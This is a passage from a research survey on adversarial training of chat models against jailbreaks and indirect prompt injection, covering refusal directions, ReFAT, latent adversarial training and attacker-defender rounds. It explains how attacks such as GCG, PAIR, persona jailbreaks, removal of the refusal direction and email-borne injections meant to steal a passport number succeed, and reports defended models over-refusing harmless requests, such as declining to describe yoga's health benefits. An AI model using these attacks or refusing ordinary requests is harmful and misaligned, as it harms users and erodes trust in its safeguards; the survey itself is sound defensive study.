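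Selecting the most effective prompts makes the match worse. Even with a perfect generator, keeping the top 16 of 1,000 prompts would put $\varepsilon$ at about 0.984, because the selection discards 98.4% of the distribution. The bound would then be 19.7, barely below 20, the largest possible difference between two risks that lie between −10 and 10. Yet the training was effective because of this selection, so the theorem does not explain the method's success.

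A perfect match would still leave gaps, because $R_{\text{pop}}$ is an average and an attacker can pick the worst case. Suppose one in 1,000 natural prompts is in a language the model handles badly. Failing on all of them would raise the risk by at most 0.02, but an attacker who translated every request into that language would always succeed.

### Training on plain harmful requests

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, got good protection with very little variety in the training prompts. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads and multiplies the output of each by a factor

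$$\alpha = \exp\!\Big[\ln 5 \cdot \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tilde q \cdot w}{\sqrt d} + b\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the head's normalised query vector, which depends on the current word and its context, and $d$ is the length of that vector. Training determines $w$ and $b$ for each head, and which heads to select. The factor lies between 0.2 and 5 because tanh lies between −1 and 1. It varies with $\tilde q$, so the same head can have more influence on one prompt and less on another. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals of the kind the model already gives, and harmless requests with its original answers.

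Adversarial training involves searching for inputs that fool the current model, but AttentionSwitch uses a fixed set of examples. When the harmful examples are all plain requests, training includes no jailbreaks.

Obidov and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, then tested them on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine kinds. The mixed version used plain requests, human-written framings and GCG strings in equal numbers. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

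| Training | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| AttentionSwitch, mixed | 96.58 | 97.7 | 10.1 |
| AttentionSwitch, plain requests | 96.44 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| AttentionSwitch, framings | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| AttentionSwitch, GCG strings | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, mixed | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 |

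Training on plain requests worked as well as training on the mixture, and training on either kind of jailbreak alone worked slightly better. This is evidence against the idea that a model must train on varied attacks to resist them. One possible reason is that these models already refused about 90% of plain harmful requests, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more reliable. Another is that AttentionSwitch trains only about 25,000 to 50,000 parameters per model, which leaves less room to memorise the details of one attack. Obidov and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the method.

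The average also makes the protection look broader than it is. Six of the nine kinds of prompt are optimised strings and one is the plain request itself. The other two are human-written framings and PAIR, so none is a translation. The optimised strings also seem to have been weak. GCG succeeded against undefended Vicuna 13B only 28% of the time, while Mazeika and colleagues report 84.9% for a Vicuna model of that size.

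The nine sets of prompts were also fixed in advance. Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR afresh against the models trained on plain requests, and both succeeded more often:

| Attack | No defence | Fixed prompts | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

These are average success rates in per cent. Training without varied attacks gave useful protection against PAIR, an attack it had never used. PAIR succeeded three times as often when it could write new prompts in response to the defended model as it did with old prompts, but most of the protection remained.

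### Refusing harmless requests

In experiments by Obidov and colleagues, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources made OpenChat reject 99.95% of harmful prompts, one of the best results among the defences they tested. However, the model then answered only 1.2% of ordinary requests.

The adversarially trained models' performance fell less, but still substantially. Llama 3's score on XSTest fell from 66.0% to between 44% and 46% after CAT, LAT, MixAT or DAT. Qwen2.5's fell from 74.8% to 54.4% after CAT, 46.4% after DAT and 38.8% after MixAT. The circuit-breaker model kept its score, but Hu and colleagues point out that its training included XSTest. In the *MixAT* experiments, Llama 3 complied with 98.0% of XSTest requests before adversarial training, so scoring methods must differ between laboratories.

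Developers can make the model more helpful but less robust by giving more weight to the term in DAT's loss that preserves ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues found that DAT, at nearly the original level of compliance, resisted Inpainting about as well as the earlier methods did at their usual settings.

AttentionSwitch raised refusals on XSTest by less than two percentage points on average, but with the mixed examples, Llama 3.1's refusals rose from 7.6% to 13.2%. Using 120 mixed examples instead of 30 raised the average rejection rate for harmful prompts from 96.6% to 99.1%, and refusals on XSTest from 10.1% to 13.0%.

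It is unknown how much usefulness the models trained on GCG lost. Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model. Fu and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of an older model and found win rates near or above 50%. Neither test measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, so some of the protection against unseen jailbreaks in both experiments may come from refusing more requests in general.

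## What do chat models trained this way represent differently?

A chat model's internal activations may show whether adversarial training has taught it to recognise harmful requests in more forms or just to refuse more readily. Most research on this concerns the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

### How to compute a refusal direction

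In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations just after the end of each request. They found the refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation for the harmless requests from the mean for the harmful ones.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations $(4, 6)$ and $(6, 4)$, and two harmless ones produce $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. The means are $(5, 5)$ and $(2, 1)$, so the refusal direction is

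$$r = (5, 5) - (2, 1) = (3, 4)$$

Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of an activation along this direction is its product with $\hat r$. For the harmful $(4, 6)$ it is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 6 = 7.2$, and for the harmless $(1, 2)$ it is 2.2. Removing the direction means subtracting the whole component:

$$(4, 6) - 7.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32, 0.24)$$

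The harmless request $(1, 2)$ ends up at the same point, so no later layer could distinguish the two requests. In a real model, they would still differ in other dimensions.

Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These interventions show that refusal depends on the direction and does not merely accompany it. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as misinformation and stereotypes. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction could represent "harm" or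 "danger" instead of refusal.

### Do different jailbreaks weaken the same feature?

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, studied four attacks on Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma: GCG's strings, PAIR's rewordings, AutoDAN's evolved framings and a set of human-written jailbreaks. For the requests on which an attack succeeded, they computed the average shift from the plain request's activations to the jailbreak's. In all three models, the shifts pointed partly against the refusal direction, and their alignment with a random direction was much weaker. This is only a correlation, so an attack could still weaken the refusal feature as a side effect and succeed for another reason.

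Yu and colleagues then ran the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on plain harmful requests (7 in the example above). The success rates of all four attacks fell dramatically. The reset would not have stopped an attack that left the feature unchanged, so weakening the feature seems to be necessary for these attacks to work.

The result may reveal less about the attacks than it appears to. Yu and colleagues measured the feature at the end of the request, just before the model answers, where it may simply represent the decision to refuse. Every successful jailbreak has to change that decision, so two attacks could have that effect in common and nothing else.

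To learn how an adversarial suffix weakens the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues took one that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B and examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to that direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but with the suffix they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed much less to refusal. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. PAIR adds no suffix, so it presumably weakens the refusal direction in some other way.

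Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared a wider range of jailbreaks, including role-play, rules against apologising, requests split into pieces, and GCG. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted the vectors of the same and other types from the model's activations as it answered. This lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14% on average, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 57% to 71%. GCG's strings look nothing like a role-play, but subtracting the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak on the three models where they tested it.

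This experiment also intervenes on the model, and the random vector is a useful control. But a jailbreak vector is the difference between requests the model answers and requests it refuses, so subtracting one may amount to adding the refusal direction, which would block a jailbreak however it worked. Evidence that the models still answered harmless requests with the vectors subtracted would help rule this out, but Ball and colleagues do not report whether they did.

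They also tested whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Most successful jailbreaks did lower the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction, but larger drops didn't consistently go with higher success rates. On Qwen 14B, a jailbreak that asks the model to play an "evil confidant" lowered the similarity relatively little but succeeded 97% of the time.

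### Training with the refusal feature removed

If different families of attack work through the same mechanism, that would explain how training against one could protect against another. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along the refusal direction exceeds 5, and a typical harmful request has a component of 7. GCG lowers it to 3 by adding a string of gibberish, and PAIR lowers it to 3 by rewording the request. A model that has learned to refuse such requests even at 3 would resist both attacks, whichever one it was trained on.

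But R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG strings, still often complied with PAIR's prompts, perhaps because it had learned to refuse prompts containing odd strings. Weakening the refusal feature directly during training removes that shortcut, because the training text contains no odd strings.

Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, does this. It computes the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and recomputes it every four steps because training changes the direction. For about half the harmful training requests, ReFAT subtracts the difference vector $r$ from the activations in most of the network's layers. In the two-dimensional example, this turns the harmful $(4, 6)$ into $(1, 2)$, the activation of a harmless request. The model still has to refuse, so it must rely on other information. ReFAT also trains the model on harmless requests with helpful answers.

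The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Refusal training uses the same harmful requests and refusals as ReFAT but does not change the activations. CAT shifts word vectors, and LAT shifts deeper activations. In the last column, the attacker removes the refusal feature, which requires access to the model's activations.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Feature removed |
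|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3, LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral, refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
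| Mistral, CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| Mistral, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |

ReFAT protected Mistral and Gemma against GCG and PAIR much better than refusal training did, although it used neither attack in training. Refusal training alone provided most of the protection against human-written jailbreaks on Mistral and all of it on Gemma. ReFAT also needed only about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, compared with 11 of each for CAT.

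A shared mechanism would predict these results, but they are weak evidence for it. CAT does not use the refusal direction, yet it protected about as well as ReFAT against GCG. ReFAT's clearest advantages were against PAIR and against removal of that direction, which is close to what it trained on. Training with a random direction removed would have shown whether the choice of direction matters. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones in models without adversarial training, and found that it was close to the most damaging in the last few layers. But random directions are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search would have been a stronger one.

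ReFAT caused little over-refusal. Llama 3 answered 97.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 97.2% before training, and Mistral answered 88.4%, down from 92.4%. The training data included 150 other XSTest examples, which may have raised the scores after training.

Some GCG strings still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama 3, often by making it answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were too similar in style, and recommend using more varied ones. If they are right, the direction they computed captures only part of what the model uses to refuse.

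### What latent adversarial training does to refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained further with shifted word vectors, and one trained further with LAT, which shifted activations at the fourth layer. They took the differences in activations between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. They then used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation each explains.

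| Version | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Shifted word vectors | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% |

Two directions explain about 74% of the variation after LAT, compared with 54% in the standard model. Most of the increase comes from the second direction, so LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions more than in one.

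Abbas and colleagues then computed a refusal vector from each version by subtracting means, and removed these vectors from the models' activations. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each version still refused. Higher percentages are better for the defender.

| Version attacked | Its own vector | Standard model's vector | LAT model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
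| Shifted word vectors | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

With the standard model's vector removed, the LAT version refused 25.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the standard model. With its own vector removed, the LAT version refused less often than either of the other versions did with their own vectors removed. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to vectors from other models but more vulnerable to its own.

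The second half of this conclusion is doubtful. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is 18 requests out of 520, and the confidence intervals overlap. The version with shifted word vectors, at 38.1%, does differ from the others, but its own vector was a poor one, since both other vectors worked better against it. An attacker who can alter activations can use any of these vectors. With the most effective one removed, the standard version refused 10.8% of requests, the version with shifted word vectors 13.7% and the LAT version 16.9%. By this measure LAT gave the most robust model, although its lead over the version with shifted word vectors could be chance.

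LAT therefore made refusal a little harder to remove and the refusal direction easier to find. The improvement is small, because the LAT version still failed to refuse about 83% of harmful requests. Removing a vector is also a different attack from a jailbreak prompt. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, LAT cut GCG's success rate by two-thirds, but removing the feature still worked 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% before LAT. How much such training strengthens refusal depends on the kind of attack.

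### Jailbreaks that work on many models

The LAT vector worked on the other two versions of Llama 2, as expected, since all three started from the same weights. Jailbreaks also transfer between models from different developers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) investigates why, using 20 open models and 33 jailbreak methods, each applied to 313 harmful requests.

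The similarity score compares how two models represent the same 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, a prompt's neighbours are the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is $50/150 \approx 0.33$.

The more a jailbreak succeeded on one model, the more likely it was to succeed on another. This relationship was never weak between two very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. To test whether similarity affects transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 shared neighbours per 100 to about 59). Jailbreaks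 that worked on Qwen then worked more often on Gemma, and the same happened with two other pairs. However, imitation can change more than the similarity score, and transfer did not rise in step with similarity during training.

The ICLR 2026 version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks built on a persona transfer between models far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. It argues that this is because personas exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. A simpler explanation might be that some models cannot read the cipher. Either way, the study tests whether the same jailbreak works on two models, so it doesn't show that training a model against personas would protect it against ciphers.

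### Evidence for several directions

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) found much less in common between jailbreaks than Ball and colleagues did. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which prompts would succeed. On new prompts from attacks in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. When they left one attack out of the training data, average accuracy on that attack was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

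A probe learns whatever predicts success in its training data. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the attack, which would not help with a new one. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even if the attacks share a mechanism, because it could predict success in training without using that mechanism. Kirch and colleagues likewise do not rule out universal features that their probes missed.

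Similarity between directions is just as open to interpretation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer an incomplete question. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and they concluded that the directions are distinct. Ball and colleagues found similarities mostly in the same range between their jailbreak vectors and took them as a sign of a common mechanism. Both readings are defensible. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, since random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, but it also means that one direction accounts for only a quarter of the other's squared length.

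Intervening on the directions is more informative here than comparing their cosine similarities. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions made a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and that the choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. Removing the safety-refusal direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. So one direction can be enough to cause refusal even when others are also involved.

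*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several directions for safety refusals alone. The researchers used gradients to search for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests, and found whole cones of them. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two perpendicular edges of a cone, every combination $\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2$ with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, so they also searched for directions that stay unchanged when another is removed, and found more than one. Having several refusal directions could explain how a ReFAT model refuses with its main refusal feature missing. It would also give an attacker other directions to weaken.

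Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identified one set of features for harmful content and another for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by about half in both models, compared with 5% and 19% when random features were suppressed. This suggests that the harm features help drive refusal.

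Their evidence on jailbreaks is correlational. They compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% less active. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma when the disguise worked, but only 10% less active in Llama. Llama may therefore have represented the requests as harmful and still answered them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a similar finding by Zhao and colleagues, who located separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. If detecting harm and refusing are separate steps, that would also explain why Ball and colleagues found no clear link between a jailbreak's success and how much it lowered apparent harmfulness.

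Adversarial training might teach a model to recognise harm in more disguises, or to refuse on weaker signs of harm, which would also make it refuse more harmless requests. Comparing the model's harm and refusal features on XSTest before and after adversarial training could distinguish these possibilities, but Yeo and colleagues studied only models with ordinary safety training.

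## What happens when attack and training are repeated in rounds?

A2T makes new examples in every epoch, but it always makes them by swapping words for synonyms. Real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Some developers therefore repeat attack and training in rounds, with an attacker who can adapt:

1. A person or another model looks for inputs that fool the current model.
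2. Other people, or a judge model, check that the successes are genuine.
3. The developers train the model on those inputs with the right answers.
4. The attacker starts again on the new model.

If the attacker succeeds less often in the next round, the model may have become more robust in general, or its weakness may have shifted to inputs the attacker has not tried yet. Jia and Liang's retrained model, for example, resisted AddSent but not a slightly modified version of it. A new round is therefore a weak test of general robustness unless the attacker changes the attack.

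### Three rounds of human-written examples

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people as attackers. Each writer saw a short passage and had to write a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open, depending on the assigned label. The writer saw the model's answer to each statement and kept trying until the model got one wrong or the tries ran out. Other people then checked the label.

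In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT. In the second, they faced a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the first round's examples, and in the third, a group that had trained on examples from both earlier rounds. The share of statements that verifiably fooled the model fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. It rose to 8.6% in the third, when the passages came from more varied sources, though it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. However, the first drop coincided with a switch to a stronger model and an increase in the limit on tries from five to ten, which can lower the share by allowing more failed attempts on difficult passages.

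The test sets show more clearly what models learned from each round. Each set contains only statements that fooled that round's model. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
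| Plus all three | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Training on examples from one round did little to improve accuracy on later rounds. The first round's examples raised accuracy by less than four points on the second round's test and by half a point on the third's. The second round's examples raised it by only four points on the third test, but by about 13 on both the first and second.

These figures probably understate the general benefit, because the second test contains only examples that writers found could still fool the model after the first round. If that round had fixed half of RoBERTa's weaknesses, every example in the second test would come from the other half. The model could therefore have improved a great deal and still do badly on the test.

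The writers changed their approach over the rounds. Numerical reasoning, such as working out a date, fell from 38% of examples in the first round to less than half that share in the third. The share of examples with inferences that depend on the meaning of a word at least doubled from 13%. Some of this shift may come from the new sources in round three, since fiction and instructions presumably contain fewer dates than Wikipedia.

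### Twenty rounds

Three rounds may be too few to cover a task. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds on a much smaller version of the same problem, with only ten passages and two labels. Three groups of workers wrote 550 statements per round. One group wrote without a model to fool, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that was trained on the new examples after every round.

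The final test did not favour any group, because eight researchers wrote its 1,000 statements about the same ten passages without a model in the loop. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the third group's adversarial examples answered 84.4% correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. It did better despite having less training data, 6,911 verified statements against 7,684.

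For the first four rounds, ordinary examples gave the best accuracy. Their benefit then levelled off, while adversarial examples kept helping and eventually gave better accuracy. The adversarial examples written against the updated model were also more varied and had more complex sentences, which fits the idea that a model that keeps changing leads writers to cover more of the task.

But these results come from ten passages, with about 700 training examples for each. Twenty rounds made the model better at questions about those passages, but not noticeably better on two outside test sets, where the three final models did about as well as each other and as the model they all started from. Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much each, because people took longer to write and check them.

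### Do adversarial questions help on other data?

Comparisons between datasets often mix up the effect of the adversarial method with differences in workers and texts. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this by assigning workers to groups at random. Of 984 participants, 741 wrote questions about the openings of Wikipedia articles. One group earned a bonus for each question that the model BERT answered incorrectly, another for each that the model ELECTRA answered incorrectly, and the third wrote questions without a model to test them on.

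The table shows the results for RoBERTa after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one. "Attempted" questions are a random sample of those written by workers trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The adversarial test comes from an earlier study, and DROP is also an adversarially built dataset.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
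|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Attempted | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 37.0 |

Adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests and hurt on most others. For BERT, ordinary questions were significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets.

The mix of questions may explain this. In the validation set, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in the matching ordinary set. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. A model trained only on questions that fooled BERT therefore sees too few easy, common ones. Including the failed attempts in training reduced the damage, and so did adding the 23,100 questions originally used to train BERT.

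Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round. In the twenty-round experiment, models trained on ordinary data were also ahead after one round, so more rounds might have reversed Kaushik and colleagues' result on similar articles. But that experiment gives no reason to expect a gain on unrelated datasets.

### How long does it take to find the next failure?

If training only moved a model's weak spot, a capable attacker should find the new one about as quickly as the old one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and treated every injury it missed as a serious failure.

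Ziegler and colleagues attacked their classifier in three rounds. First, contractors wrote examples by hand. Next, a language model paraphrased those examples. Finally, contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues gave every version of the classifier the same total number of training texts to keep the comparison fair.

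| Contractors' method | Minutes per failure, before | Minutes per failure, after |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

Failures took about twice as long to find, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were already present in those versions. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that repeated rounds can remove weaknesses without creating new ones.

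The contractors had used both methods in training, however, and tended to rely on familiar tactics. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries that it missed. The 26 minutes a contractor needed is therefore a poor guide to how long someone with a different approach would need.

Performance on ordinary data did not detectably change. Among 2,447 injurious texts, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two after it. It flagged about a quarter of harmless texts both times, because the researchers had set it to reject anything with an injury score of 0.2% or higher. The classifier missed so few texts to begin with that halving its true failure rate would have changed the count by only about one.

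### An attacker that learns too

People are slow and expensive attackers, so researchers working on chat models have recently trained other models to attack them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model as the attacker and gave it strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks. The attacker analyzed its failed attempts, proposed new strategies and trained on the ones that worked. The researchers then trained the defender, which began as a circuit-breaker model, to refuse the successful prompts.

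Wang and colleagues ran two rounds. They tested each pairing on 100 harmful requests left out of training, with eight attempts per request, and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Original | 55% |
| Trained in round 1 | Original | 73% |
| Trained in round 1 | Trained in round 1 | 4% |
| Trained in round 2 | Trained in round 1 | 9% |
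| Trained in round 2 | Trained in round 2 | 7% |

The 9% is the most informative figure because the attacker had trained against the defender it faced. Nobody retrained the attacker against the final defender, so the 7% is comparable to the earlier 4%. The drop from 9% to 7% is only two requests, so nearly all the measured gain came in the first round.

The attacker may also have stopped learning because it trains on its successful attacks, and it had few against the new defender. It still worked against a model it had never trained against, which was protected by latent adversarial training. The attacker from the first round succeeded on 57% of requests to that model, and the one from the second round succeeded on 60%.

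The successful attack strategies changed between rounds. Fiction and role-play was the largest category at first, with about a quarter of the successes, but fell below 5% in the second round. Neutral technical language and hypothetical questions became the largest categories. There were presumably fewer successes overall by then, so these two strategies could have gained share without becoming more effective.

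Wang and colleagues also tried five attacks that they had left out of the attacker's initial reading. Four of them almost always failed even against the original defender. The fifth, which adapts a prompt template to its target, had a success rate of 100% at first, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. The defender therefore improved against an unseen attack, but only partially and mostly in the second round. The 100% figure comes from a rule-based check, whereas a judge model rated most of the original defender's replies as safe.

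The defender's average score on eleven tests of ordinary ability barely changed, from 56.2 to 56.3, but its score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 68.5 and its score on a programming test rose from 28.7 to 42.7.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

A chat model that reads email or documents for its user can also be attacked by indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model will retrieve. The aim might be to make the model send private data to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong, and the instructions need not look harmful.

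*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injections. The team used automated attackers to produce thousands of successful injections, and trained the model on responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

The fixed test used 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against the older Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The adaptive test ran the attacks again with Gemini 2.5 as the target. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for stealing a passport number, first for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5. The adversarial training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

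| Attack | How it searches | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Rewords the injection, with branches | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | Rewords it using a learned score | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | Adds random-looking strings | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

The problem would have looked mostly solved if the replayed prompts had been the only test. Shi and colleagues say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion without the adaptive test. However, the two tests used different tools and data, so adaptation does not account for the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%.

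As with R2D2, odd strings stopped working but fluent rewording often still worked. Measured by the number of queries needed, training made almost no difference to an attacker who could reword and try again. TAP found its best injection for the calendar after 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 to Gemini 2.0.

The test used the same attack methods as the training, so even the good results only show resistance to familiar attacks, applied to new conversations and in one case a new tool. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in more than its adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 is easier to attack with ordinary language because it follows instructions better, which would hide some of the training's benefit.

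A much simpler defence worked better on the calendar task. Adding a warning against sharing private information after the retrieved text cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and the rate against Gemini 2.5 with the warning was 6.2%. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues recommend combining several defences and do not expect training alone to make a model immune.

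Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than fixed ones. In tests of eight other defences with three attacks each, the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the fixed version worked better, probably because the defended model gave the search poor guidance, as the voting version of SAFER did. A careful evaluation therefore runs both and reports the higher success rate.

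### Training attackers and defenders together

By 2026, developers were updating attacker and defender within a single training run. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternate between the two every few steps. The attacker makes several attempts at the same harmful request, a judge model gives each a reward $r$, and the training strengthens whatever did better than the group's average:

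$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If four attempts earn rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others get −0.6 each. The attacker therefore becomes more likely to repeat its one success, and the reward does not favour an attempt for being different.

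Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's prompts became less and less varied, and two published remedies did not fix this. The defender stayed useful and its safety was still competitive with earlier methods, but they warn that it may be less robust to attacks unlike those it trained on. A defender can learn only from the attacks it meets, and an attacker that keeps using one successful formula exposes it to very few kinds.

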